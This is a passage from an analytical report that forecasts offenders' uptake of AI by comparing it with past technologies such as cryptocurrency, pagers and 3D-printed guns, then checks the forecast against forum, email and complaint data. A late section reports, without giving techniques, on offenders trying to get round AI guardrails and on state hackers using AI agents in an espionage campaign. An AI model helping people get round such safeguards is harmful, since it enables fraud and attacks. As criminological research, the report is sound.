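The treatment of exchanges explains another large part of the difference. Foley and colleagues were measuring trade in goods and services, so they left out payments to and from exchanges. Makarov and Schoar (2022), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, put illegal transactions at under 3 per cent of Bitcoin's total volume, or $2.4 billion in 2020. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their work, 80 per cent of volume in an average week can be traced to exchanges. If the same was true in the earlier period, Foley and colleagues' 23 per cent applies to only a fifth of the money, and the illegal share of the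 total falls to about 4.6 per cent. It falls to 2.6 per cent if we count only the users they had directly linked to crime, who accounted for 13 per cent of value. These calculations mix figures from different years, so the close match with Makarov and Schoar may be partly luck, but they suggest that the two studies' findings are much closer than their headline figures.

The tracing companies' figures are lower still. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* estimates the illicit share of volume at 0.14 per cent in 2024, down from 0.61 per cent in 2023. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* (2026) puts the 2024 share at 1.3 per cent, about nine times as high.

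| Estimate | Period | Illegal share | What counts as illegal | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foley and colleagues | 2009 to April 2017 | 46% of transactions, 23% of value | All payments by users classed as mainly illegal | Bitcoin payments of $1 or more, without exchanges |
| Makarov and Schoar | 2020 | Under 3% of value | Transactions identified as illegal | All Bitcoin volume |
| *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) | 2024 | 0.14% of value | Money linked to known illicit addresses and, for some crimes, suspected ones | Volume that Chainalysis can attribute, in all cryptocurrencies |
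| TRM Labs | 2025 | 1.2% of value | Money received by illicit entities, including sanctioned ones | Volume that TRM can attribute, in all cryptocurrencies |

The companies' initial estimates are low because they depend on identifying illicit addresses. If an offline drug dealer buys bitcoin with cash, nothing on the ledger marks the payment as criminal. Chainalysis expects its 2024 share to rise as it identifies more addresses, so a newly published figure is better treated as a minimum.

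Some of Foley and colleagues' figures are also biased upwards. They estimate that illegal users moved $76 billion a year by April 2017, and compare this with the roughly $100 billion a year that Americans spent on illegal drugs in 2010. But a purchase on a drug market usually involves one payment from the buyer to the market and another from the market to the seller, so adding up payments could count the same sale twice. Their 27 million illegal "users" are groups of addresses that seem to belong together, and one person can control several groups.

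Totals for illicit cryptocurrency can rise without more offenders taking up the technology. TRM Labs counted a record $158 billion in illicit funds in 2025, and attributes the rise partly to new sanctions, use by governments, and better identification of addresses. Chainalysis found that the cryptocurrency received by sanctioned entities rose by 694 per cent in a year (Garcia, 2026, *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto*). When a government sanctions an exchange, money that it handles can immediately become illicit, even if its customers behave as before.

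A falling share can be just as misleading, because illegal use can grow while legal use grows faster. Foley and colleagues estimate that between the start of 2016 and April 2017, illegal users increased from 21 million to 27 million while legal users increased from 21 million to 77 million. The illegal share of users therefore fell from a half to about a quarter.

All four estimates measure the share of cryptocurrency activity that is criminal. Forecasting uptake requires the share of crime that involves cryptocurrency, which can be very different. If every ransomware gang took payment only in bitcoin, uptake in that crime would be 100 per cent, yet ransoms could still be a tiny fraction of all Bitcoin payments. The Dutch study is small and old, but it measures the kind of share a forecast requires, which is the proportion of the criminal groups examined that used cryptocurrency.

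## Turning past cases into an estimate

The telephone, internet and cryptocurrency cases provide about a dozen uptake lags, ranging from two years to about 15. With a range that wide, anyone can find an example to support what they already believe about AI. Transport planners face a similar temptation when they estimate the cost of a road or railway. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends that they take the outside view, which means identifying a relevant class of past projects, working out how their outcomes were distributed, and comparing the new project with that distribution.

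Forecasting offenders' uptake takes a few more steps:

1. Name the crime, the step in its script that the technology would change, and the level of use that counts as routine.
2. List earlier technologies that did the same job in a crime, before looking up how quickly offenders adopted them.
3. Record the lag, the speed of growth, the ceiling and the defenders' response for each one, and mark whatever is missing.
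4. Base the estimate on the whole spread of lags instead of the average alone.
5. Adjust for differences between the new technology and the old ones, but only as far as the evidence justifies.

A past technology's use matters more than its design when choosing a comparison for AI. Someone forecasting AI-written scam messages should start with email, which served the same purpose, even though exploit kits are more similar to AI as software.

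According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the UK Department for Transport tells promoters to add a percentage to their cost estimates, based on the spread of past overruns. For a road, the addition is 15 per cent if the funder will accept a 50 per cent risk of going over budget, and 32 per cent if the funder will accept only a 20 per cent risk. Criminal uptake that comes earlier than expected usually does more harm than uptake that comes later, so a cautious agency should likewise plan for one of the shorter lags in the class.

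### Technologies that offenders passed over

Researchers wrote about phone cloning and ransomware because offenders took them up. Few people write the history of a tool that criminals ignored, so a class built from published histories makes uptake look more certain than it is. The histories show how long uptake took when it happened. A forecast also needs the chance that it happens at all:

chance of routine use within t years = chance that offenders ever adopt the technology × share of adopted technologies that took t years or less

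Suppose half of all the technologies offenders adopted reached routine use within eight years. If offenders eventually adopt every technology that could help them, a new one has a 50 per cent chance of routine use within eight years. If they adopt only half, the chance is 25 per cent. Nobody knows what proportion they adopt, but two technologies show what the usual histories leave out.

The first is Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. Memory chips store data in rows of cells, and a program that repeatedly reads one row can change bits in neighboring rows. An attacker may be able to use the changed bits to take control of the computer. The first paper on Rowhammer, in 2014, found the flaw in 110 of 129 memory modules. *Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?* (2020) found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack, and Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemology of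 Rowhammer Attacks*, still knew of no case outside academia.

One reason is that the laboratory results made the attack look easier than it was. For *FLIPPYRAM* (2026), Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues handed out thousands of USB sticks with software that tried the attack automatically, and received results from 822 computers. The software first had to work out each computer's memory layout, and it succeeded on 45 per cent of them. It changed bits on only 93 of the 822, or 11 per cent, whereas earlier laboratory studies had mostly reported between 30 and 100 per cent. Even 11 per cent may be too high for ordinary victims, because many of the tools relied on a memory setting that their computers would not have. The researchers still think that a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent is enough to interest attackers, and that better tools could double it.

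Criminals also had easier options. Hughes and colleagues argue that the cybercrime underground lacks the money, skills and equipment for frontier research and is much better at adapting mature products. A gang that can buy stolen passwords has little reason to develop an attack that fails on most computers. A spy agency could have used Rowhammer without anyone noticing, but routine criminal use would probably have been discovered by now.

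Offenders were slow to adopt 3D-printed guns. The American activist Cody Wilson put the plans for a printed pistol, the Liberator, online in May 2013. Police tests found that it worked but endangered the shooter as well as the target, according to *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*. In *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024) searched news and police reports worldwide and found 186 cases up to August 2023. The first was an arrest in Japan in mid-2014. There were fewer than ten cases a year until 2020, and the number rose sharply from 2021.

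Part of that rise reflects more police forces publishing such cases. But designs also improved, from single-shot pistols that could explode to semi-automatic weapons that combined printed and metal parts, and enthusiasts wrote better instructions. Using police data, the gun control group Everytown found that 20 US cities recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024 (WYSU, *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*, 2025). The number grew by nearly 80 per cent a year, though printed guns were still a small share of all guns recovered. A lawyer at another gun control group said that growth was fastest where gun laws were strictest, which makes sense because a printed gun offers little advantage to someone who can easily get an ordinary one.

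In 2019 a forecaster could reasonably have listed printed guns among the technologies that offenders had passed over, but offenders later adopted them. "Passed over" therefore only means "not adopted yet". Offenders have not yet adopted Rowhammer, so a forecaster should record it as a lag of more than 11 years, because leaving it out would bias the reference class towards fast uptake.

### The cases side by side

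The table puts these two technologies alongside the earlier cases. A question mark indicates a gap in the evidence.

| Case | Job in the crime | Lag in years | Speed of growth | Ceiling | Defenders' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email in advance-fee fraud | Reaching victims | About 3 | ? | ? | ? |
| Pagers in drug dealing | Arranging sales | At most 9 | ? | ? | Bans for minors, limits on payphones |
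| Mobile phones, large traffickers | Running the business | Under 10 | ? | ? | Wiretaps |
| Mobile phones, street dealers | Arranging sales | Over 10 | ? | ? | Wiretaps, phone forensics |
| Phone cloning | Calling free and anonymously | About 8 | Losses peaked 4–5 years after rapid growth began | ? | First fix failed, later ones nearly ended it |
| Payphone toll fraud | Selling stolen calls | ? | ? | ? | Third attempt ended it |
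| Rented criminal tools | Supplying skill and labour | About 15 | ? | ? | Seizures of booters worked for weeks |
| CAPTCHA-solving software | Registering fake accounts | Stalled, start date unknown | ? | Low, because people were cheaper | Websites changed their puzzles |
| Bitcoin in online drug markets | Taking payment | 2 | ? | ? | Police closed markets, others replaced them |
| Bitcoin in ransomware | Collecting ransoms | Under 5 | ? | All ransoms, according to Europol | ? |
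| Bitcoin among online bank thieves | Laundering | At most 7 | ? | ? | ? |
| Cryptocurrency in large investment scams | Taking payment | About 8 | ? | ? | ? |
| Cryptocurrency in organised crime generally | Laundering | 5 to 17 | ? | ? | ? |
| 3D-printed guns | Getting a weapon | About 8 | Nearly 80% a year in 20 US cities, 2020–24 | ? | Laws, lawsuits, pressure on printer makers |
| Rowhammer | Taking over a computer | Over 11, not yet reached | None | ? | Memory makers' fixes, which researchers keep defeating |

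Thirteen of the 15 rows have a lag or a bound on it. The median lag is about eight years. Three cases took five years or less, and at least three took more than ten. An agency that can accept an even chance of routine use arriving earlier than planned would plan for it after eight years, and one that can accept only a one-in-five chance would plan for it after about five.

These figures are rough. The three years for email stands in for "a few years". Several entries are upper limits, so the true median could be a year or two lower. The lags also end at different points. The drug-market lag ends when Silk Road opened, while the cloning lag ends when the fraud began to grow rapidly.

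The ceiling column is nearly empty. Ransomware, which depends unusually heavily on cryptocurrency, is the only case with a measured level of uptake.

### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

When past cases can't supply a ceiling, a forecaster may hope to get one by fitting a curve to the new technology's own growth. The usual formula for an S-shaped diffusion curve is the logistic function:

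s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

- s(t) is the share of offences that involve the technology at time t.
- K is the ceiling, the share at which uptake levels off.
- r is the growth rate. While s is far below K, the share grows by a fraction of about r in each unit of time.
- m is the midpoint, the time when the share reaches half of K and is growing fastest.
- exp is the exponential function, which raises the number 2.718… to the power in the brackets.

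Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI tool features in 5 per cent of some type of fraud at month 12 and 20 per cent at month 24. Rearranging the formula gives K/s − 1 = exp(−r(t − m)), and the left side shrinks by the same factor every 12 months. If the ceiling is 60 per cent, the left side falls from 11 to 2, a factor of 5.5. Dividing by 5.5 again gives 0.364 for month 36, so the share is 60 ÷ 1.364, or 44 per cent. If the ceiling is 25 per cent, the left side falls from 4 to 0.25, a factor of 16, and the share at month 36 is just under 25 per cent.

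| Ceiling K | Growth rate r per month | Midpoint m | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.23 | Month 18 | 5% | 12.5% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 0.14 | Month 29 | 5% | 10.5% | 20% | 44% | 56% |
| 100% | 0.13 | Month 35 | 5% | 10.3% | 20% | 54% | 85% |

All three curves fit the first two measurements perfectly. An extra measurement at month 18 would barely help tell them apart, because they differ by at most about two percentage points then, and no source of crime data is that accurate. The FBI's AI label, for example, depends on whether victims happen to mention AI.

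*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data on an S-curve generally contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the midpoint. Forecasters who fit S-curves anyway tend to place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. One team that fitted a logistic curve to COVID-19 cases in July 2020 predicted 14.12 million infections worldwide, but the real total was at least ten times higher by the following year.

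The final level of adoption is hard to estimate while adoption is still under way, even for solar panels, where the data are better than any we have on offenders. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about* (2019) applied a similar model to solar power country by country and produced an adequate estimate of the final level only for Germany. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) repeated its fit with the latest months removed and found that the estimates stabilized only once installations had passed their peak.

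Another difficulty is that early figures come entirely from the groups Rogers called innovators and early adopters. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the ceiling on adoption can't be inferred from these figures if later groups behave differently. For example, skilled members of hacking forums could take up an AI coding tool quickly while most fraudsters never use it.

Outside knowledge improves an estimate of the ceiling more than a better curve fit does. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy measurements of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did, although a single trial could be much further off. Past crimes could in principle supply a growth rate, but the table's speed column is almost as empty as its ceiling column. The crime script is more useful.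 If only 30 per cent of frauds involve writing to strangers, a tool that writes to strangers can't be used at that step in more than 30 per cent of frauds.

The textbook survey *Forecasting* (2020) warns that fitted curves often flatten too early and too low, and advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. That advice could be wrong for crime, because defenders respond. Sandberg and colleagues treat an early estimate as a minimum when the limits on growth build up steadily, but as a maximum when they strengthen quickly soon after growth starts. A bank that changes its checks as soon as it notices a new fraud would impose the second kind of limit.

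A logistic curve also can't represent a decline, which is common in crime. In 2020, New York police seized 10 ghost guns, which are homemade firearms printed or assembled from parts. In 2024 they had seized 304 by 10 August. They seized 168 in the same period of 2025 and 199 in that of 2026, about 6 per cent of all guns seized, according to Kriegstein (2026), in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*. A logistic curve fitted to the years up to 2024 would have missed this fall, which the police attribute to enforcement, lawsuits against sellers and new laws on shipments, though they say that printed guns are still increasing.

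### Testing the method on cryptocurrency

A holdout test sets some cases aside and checks whether the others would have predicted them. Suppose a forecaster in January 2009 had wanted to know when offenders would routinely use Bitcoin. The telephone and internet record then contained five usable lags: about three years for email, about eight for cloning, at most nine for pagers, under ten for traffickers' mobile phones and over ten for street dealers'. The trade in rented tools had not yet matured, so its lag was unknown. The median of the five lags is eight or nine years, which gives a forecast of 2017 or 2018, with a range from 2012 to some time after 2019.

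Large investment scams took about eight years, as predicted. Online bank thieves were laundering money through bitcoin within seven years, a little early. Ransomware took under five years, inside the range but at least three years ahead of the central estimate. Online drug markets took two years, faster than any case in the class. The date for organised crime in general is too vague to score. Three of the four scored cases therefore fell within the range, and wherever the forecast was clearly wrong, offenders had moved sooner than predicted.

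Price probably explains some of this, since early mobile phones were expensive and Bitcoin was not. Email was the only technology in the class that was cheap from the start of its lag. Its three-year lag would have been a much better guide to drug markets and ransomware, but a poor guide to investment scams.

The older cases would have predicted part of the pattern of uptake. Drug traffickers with money and a pressing need adopted mobile phones before street dealers did, and online offenders likewise adopted Bitcoin before traditional groups did. The hustlers at the bus terminal came back soon after the first block, which would have suggested that closing Silk Road would not end the trade.

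Two other predictions about Bitcoin would have failed. A forecaster who used email as a precedent would have expected offenders to adopt Bitcoin after the public did, but they adopted it first. One who used phone cloning would have been wrong to expect a lasting technical fix, because no company controls Bitcoin the way phone companies control their networks.

Real forecasts from before Bitcoin had similar strengths and weaknesses. *Predicting Crime*, a Department of Justice Canada review of predictions made around 2000, predicted that the internet would help offenders launder money and that cryptography would help them hide illegal transactions. This described well how offenders would use Bitcoin, but the review's discussion of technology included no prediction of a new kind of money or of when one might arrive.

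The same interval of eight or nine years can be tested on the two technologies that offenders adopted late or not at all. For printed guns, counting from the Liberator in 2013 gives 2021 or 2022, and cases began to rise sharply in 2021. For Rowhammer, counting from the first paper in 2014 gives 2022 or 2023, but by 2025 researchers still knew of no real attack.

None of these tests is truly blind, because whoever chooses the telephone cases today already knows what happened with Bitcoin and can hardly avoid favouring cases that would have predicted it. In a fairer test, someone who had never studied cryptocurrency crime would choose the cases.

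### How much depends on the choice of cases

Thirteen lags contain less information than the number suggests. Five of them come from cryptocurrency and four from phones and pagers, mostly in the US. Whatever made one use of Bitcoin fast, such as its low cost, probably made the others fast too. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent cases such a group is worth, where n is the number of cases and c is the average correlation between them:

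effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

If c were 0.3, which is only a guess, the 13 cases would give about as much information as three independent ones. This matters most when estimating the chance of a surprise. With n independent past cases, the chance that the next one is faster than all of them is 1 ÷ (n + 1), which is about 7 per cent for 13 cases but 25 per cent for three. A forecaster who treats two years as the shortest possible lag therefore takes a considerable risk.

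The obvious remedy is to add cases, but the added cases will be less similar. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) notes that Kahneman and Tversky gave no rule for building a reference class except to use similar cases. A large class gives more information about the spread, while a class of very close matches may be too small to be reliable. For reaching victims, the closest match in the table is email, and a class limited to it would have only one case.

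This leaves the forecaster with a lot of freedom, and the choice of reference class can matter more than any later step. In the British transport figures, accepting a 20 per cent risk of overrun instead of a 50 per cent risk raises the addition to a road's estimated cost from 15 to 32 per cent. Classing the project as a railway raises the addition to 40 per cent, even if the accepted risk stays at 50 per cent.

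The effect on an AI forecast is just as large. The next table gives the median date for routine use in a single type of crime, counted from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Reference class | Cases | Median lag | Routine use by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dated cases | 13 | 8 years | Late 2030 |
| Communication (email, pagers, mobile phones) | 4 | 9–10 years | Late 2031 or 2032 |
| Collecting or moving money | 5 | 7 years | Late 2029 |
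| Cheap and open to anyone from the start | 7 | 5 years | Late 2027 |

The last class consists of email, the five uses of cryptocurrency, and street dealers' phones. The lag for the phones is counted from the launch of prepaid service, which cuts it from over ten years to about three. This class is probably the best match for ChatGPT, which was free and needed only a web browser, and the holdout test also suggests that expensive devices are a poor guide to cheap ones. But five of its seven cases involve cryptocurrency, and it leaves out Rowhammer and printed guns, the two cases added to correct for selection bias.

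Forecasters can limit their discretion by writing down the class and the starting dates before they look up the lags, and by publishing the results for rival classes. Here, using the broad class and the cheap one, the median falls between late 2027 and late 2030. The two classes differ more on early uptake. Two of the 13 cases in the broad class took three years or less, compared with three of the seven in the cheap class. So the chance that offenders were already using AI routinely in a given type of crime by late 2025 was between 15 and 43 per cent. It should have been highest where AI does the job that email did.

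## Checking the estimate against offenders' use of AI since 2022

ChatGPT has been available for four years, which is long enough to compare what offenders have done with AI against what the older cases would have led a forecaster to expect. Those cases support three predictions:

- Offenders will take up AI first in frauds that depend on sending large numbers of messages, as advance-fee fraudsters took up email.
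- Technical crime will change slowly. Most online offenders reuse old tools, and they left Rowhammer to the laboratories.
- People who already have skills will gain the most, except where a service does the whole job for its customers, as booters did.

Based on past lags, the chance that offenders were using AI routinely in a given type of crime by late 2025 was 15 to 43 per cent. If this estimate is right, roughly that share of crime types should have reached routine use by then.

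### How researchers studied the forums

Three teams have looked for discussion of AI in what offenders write to one another. Dupont and colleagues read conversations from 21 forums, ranging from beginners' sites to ones that vet their members. Hughes and colleagues took a much larger sample from forums that anyone can join. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) counted mentions of AI in nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the Tor network.

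| Study | Period | Material | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | January to July 2025 | 163 conversations, 2,264 messages | Read and coded all of it |
| Hughes and colleagues, first sample | November 2022 to December 2025 | 97,895 threads | Sorted it by computer, analysed 3,203 threads by hand |
| Hughes and colleagues, extended sample | November 2022 to July 2026 | 175,290 threads | Sorted it by computer, analysed 575 threads by hand |
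| Sundriyal and colleagues | February 2018 to January 2026 | 373,024 posts and comments | Counted matches for 32 AI-related expressions |

Dupont and colleagues used search tools from Flare Systems, a company that monitors forums and employs one of the three researchers, to find the conversations they studied. They left out threads about sexual images, automated cryptocurrency investing and long lists of free AI tools. Some of the 1,661 people who posted may have been undercover security analysts, who have to join in to keep their access.

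Hughes and colleagues searched for words as common as "model" and "prompt", so many of the 97,895 threads they found have little to do with criminal use of AI. A program that groups threads by the similarity of their text found 122 topics. Only 11 were about AI, and those never had more than 100 threads in a month. This is an undercount, because the program couldn't assign a topic to 44 per cent of the threads on six boards known to be about AI.

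A language model also picked out threads about AI-assisted coding. About 80 per cent of its picks were relevant, but on their own they would have made such coding look much more common than it was in the random samples. This is a problem for the 2026 update, in which the model picked 548 of the 575 threads.

The Dread study's search terms include "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT" but not "AI" on its own, so it misses a fraudster who wrote only that they had "used AI". It also covers only one English-language forum, and none of the nine communities it examined is devoted to romance or investment scams.

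### Fraud that depends on volume

The first prediction has held up well. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members mainly used AI for low-level fraud and get-rich-quick schemes. Members filled websites with text to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, sold AI-written ebooks and kept up conversations in romance scams. Each item earns very little, so people running these schemes had automated as much as they could long before ChatGPT. Many of the schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still needed hours of copying, editing and checking.

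Dupont and colleagues likewise found more promising ideas for scams than for malware, including call-centre assistants that would suggest replies to staff or speak to victims themselves. But they judged that AI use was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025.

Email filters recorded much heavier use in the same months. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to analyse a large set of unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Nobody can be sure whether a person or AI wrote a given email, so the team measured its detector's mistakes by assuming that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release and treating any of those emails that the detector flagged as a false alarm. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that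 by April 2025, AI had generated 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment.

The 51 per cent is a share of messages, and much spam is unwanted advertising, so it does not measure fraud. The figure may also include emails that a person drafted and AI tidied up. Barracuda found that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the others, but were no more urgent in tone. Some were reworded versions of the same message, perhaps because attackers were testing which got past filters. Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mostly improving the quality of their emails and not changing their strategies.

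Other companies' figures range so widely that they are hard to use.

| Figure from | Period | Type of email | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda | April 2025 | Spam | 51% |
| Barracuda | April 2025 | Business email compromise | 14% |
| Hoxhunt | Most of 2025 | Phishing | Under 5% |
| Research cited by Kaseya | Reported for 2025 | Phishing | 83% |
| Research cited by Kaseya | Reported for 2025 | Business email compromise | 40% |

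The Hoxhunt figure comes from Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026), which also reports a 14-fold increase late in the year. If the AI-generated share of phishing rose 14-fold, it could have gone from 1 per cent to 14 per cent, or from just under 5 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. Kaseya's figures, in ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*, count emails that use AI "in some way", which could include emails in which AI only corrected a spelling mistake. Barracuda's figures are the most useful of these because the researchers measured false alarms and applied one method to both types of email.

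Spammers probably adopted AI first because they need a lot of text and don't care much about any one recipient, whereas Barracuda points out that business email compromise depends on precision. That may not fully explain the difference, because Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and described most of them as low-effort, generic messages. An opening message of one vague line leaves little for AI to write and little for a detector to examine.

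AI could already do far more than most fraudsters used it for. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written test emails with real phishing emails that people had reported since September 2023. Between 75 and 92 per cent of the test emails were personalised, against 8.6 per cent of the real targeted ones. An estimate of uptake based on the test emails would have been about ten times too high.

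Phishing counts also give no sign that AI-generated text has multiplied the number of phishing sites. The industry group APWG counted 1,069,681 sites in the second quarter of 2026, 10 per cent more than in the first. June's total of 425,808 was the highest in more than three years, but well below the 597,789 of April 2023. These counts depend on what people report, and some email systems block users from forwarding suspicious messages to APWG.

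A rise that coincides with the spread of AI can have another cause. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) studied text-message scams that people had described on Reddit, and found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in those that try to get the victim to reply. ChatGPT became popular during that period, but phishing kits were also becoming easier to get. The researchers could not tell which messages AI had written.

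### Deepfakes and what victims lose

Complaints from victims show a type of fraud that hardly appears on the forums. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2 per cent of the total, according to PPC Land. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists several techniques: fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents, and videos that imitate public figures or relatives. The $893 million in losses from these complaints therefore covers more than deepfakes.

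The average AI-linked complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, against $21,000 for all complaints. The difference may come from the kinds of fraud in which victims mention AI, so it does not show that AI makes fraud twice as profitable. Investment fraud, which tends to involve large sums, made up 71 per cent of AI-linked losses and only 41 per cent of all losses, based on figures in iTnews.

AI-linked losses outside investment fraud came to $261 million. They include losses from calls in which a cloned voice pretends to be a relative in trouble. These calls get a lot of publicity, but by the FBI's labels they caused at most about 1 per cent of all reported losses. The labels probably miss many cases. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million in AI-linked losses.

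Hughes and colleagues found that forum members who discussed deepfakes in commercial fraud were mostly speculating or repeating news reports. Members did describe using cloned voices and faked pictures in romance scams. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the larger frauds are run by professional operations that don't use open forums.

The evidence about those operations is thin. Europol's *The blueprint of criminal opportunism*, the summary of its 2026 report on the EU's most threatening networks, lists AI among the things these networks use "to scale operations while minimising risk", but doesn't give the share that use it. Dupont and colleagues cite Chainalysis for early evidence that AI tools make online scams considerably larger and more profitable, but add that this could describe a small group of innovators. Scammers who could afford the tools may also have been larger and more profitable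 before they bought them, which would explain some of the difference.

### Technical crime

Sundriyal and colleagues sorted nine communities on Dread into six stages of a fraud, from getting hacking tools to laundering the proceeds. Hackers there talk about AI more than fraudsters do, which at first seems to contradict the historical pattern.

| Stage | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
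|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The last two stages account for only eight of the 1,102 mentions. Some shortage is expected because those stages are small, but at the average rate for everything outside the hacking community, they would have had about 24 mentions. The first mention in the bank community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came 27 months after it.

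Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that offenders first use AI in the early stages of fraud and barely use it in the late ones. Their table supports a narrower conclusion. They classify false documents as a late stage, but people in that category mention AI as often as people who discuss fraud methods, and about twice as often as people who trade card data. The clearest difference in the table is between hackers and everyone else.

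After ChatGPT's release, posts about AI in the hacking community got no more replies than other posts, while those in the card-data communities got a median of eight replies, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues take this to mean that AI had become an ordinary subject among hackers but was still a novelty elsewhere. None of this shows that anyone committed a crime with AI, and hackers may just enjoy discussing new software.

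Hughes and colleagues found little evidence of AI use that was specific to hacking. They saw no credible account of a forum member using AI to discover a new software flaw, no serious malware for sale with a language model inside it, and almost no discussion of AI running botnets or denial-of-service attacks. Members who coded with AI mostly did ordinary programming, often for their day jobs or hobbies. They used chatbots as they had once used search engines and question-and-answer sites.

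AI developers have seen offenders try AI for technical work, which forum members seldom describe. Most of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed at Anthropic had used Claude to develop attack tools. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers working for the Chinese state used AI agents against their targets. According to Hughes and colleagues, the agents mostly coordinated common open-source tools so that the group could work on a larger scale, and a published rebuttal pointed to a high failure rate. Dupont and colleagues note that the AI also invented results, which hindered the attackers.

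That campaign is a poor guide to ordinary crime, because a state can pay skilled staff to keep correcting a tool's mistakes. An extortion gang has to earn back what it spends, and the AI-run ransomware attack that lost its key was unlikely to cover its costs.

In January 2026, forum members began to adopt Claude on a large scale for vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. The software industry was doing the same at the time. Most of the members' programs were still generic ones that an illegal business happens to need. Hughes and colleagues also saw some use of AI agents, mainly for dull administrative work and for running bots. This use could matter more than better malware, because a shortage of people to do such work held back booters.

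The size of the change is uncertain. The number of threads that matched the search terms rose by 77,395 in the seven months to July 2026. If those were all new threads, the monthly rate had quadrupled. But "model" and "prompt" also match a lot of idle talk about AI, which also increased in 2026, and the updated collection may include older threads. The separate count of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly early in the year, so the language model's biased selections are less likely to explain the whole change.

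### Who gained, and what guardrails did

Experienced programmers benefited most, which matches the third prediction. Forum members told one another that a user needs to know what to ask for and how to recognise a mistake. Novices complained throughout the period that they could not get working programs. In 2026 the complaints were increasingly about projects that had grown into code their owners did not understand and could not repair. For most novices, using a ready-made script was still easier.

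Products that promised to remove the need for skill did badly. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI tools mentioned in 50 conversations, but only six came up more than twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams or as ordinary chatbots under another name. The apparent developers of one well-known tool shut it down and admitted it was only an unrestricted chatbot. Hughes and colleagues found long, excited threads about such tools but hardly anyone who had done anything useful with them. They also think AI is a poor way for many beginners to learn hacking, because those beginners join forums partly for the company.

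Even skilled users did not obviously earn more. In 2026, according to Hughes and colleagues, members often announced that they had finished software with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from it. Prices for freelance programming were falling, and some people were supplementing their income from fraud with low-paid manual work. When everybody can produce the same thing faster, competition can take away the gain, so uptake can be high with little uplift.

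Similarly, some romance scammers said they were losing victims to AI companions and that people had become suspicious of anything that looked automated. A few responded by offering fewer, more personal conversations at a higher price.

Guardrails seem to have slowed novices down. Hughes and colleagues found that users had some early success in getting around them but grew frustrated after late 2024, when methods became hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many users turned to models they could run on their own computers, but these models were slower and less capable, and needed expensive equipment. By 2026 the remaining methods of getting around guardrails had become more elaborate. The finding about guardrails is more convincing because Hughes and colleagues are generally critical of the AI industry.

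Dupont and colleagues provide some independent support. Attempts to defeat guardrails were one of the most common subjects in the conversations they studied. Experienced members also warned that AI companies watch what users type and cooperate with the police. Even when a guardrail fails, the expectation that the company keeps records can therefore still deter someone.

This evidence comes from complaints, and people who have found a reliable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. Guardrails also do little to stop offenders from getting help with generic programming, because a request for a customer database looks the same whether the business sells shoes or stolen passwords. They probably have the most effect on novices who make obviously criminal requests.

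### Sexual images of real people

Unskilled users did gain quickly from AI in one area. In the second quarter of 2023, a forum user was selling AI-made nude pictures of any woman the customer chose, for $1 each or $40 for 50. The buyer needed no technical ability because the service, like a booter, did all the work.

None of the past cases involved a technology that did this job, so they gave no reason to expect it. Dupont and colleagues left such threads out of their study because most came from low-level hacking forums and seemed peripheral to how innovations spread in cybercrime. That was reasonable for a study of hackers, but it excluded the clearest example of AI giving unskilled people a new ability to do harm.

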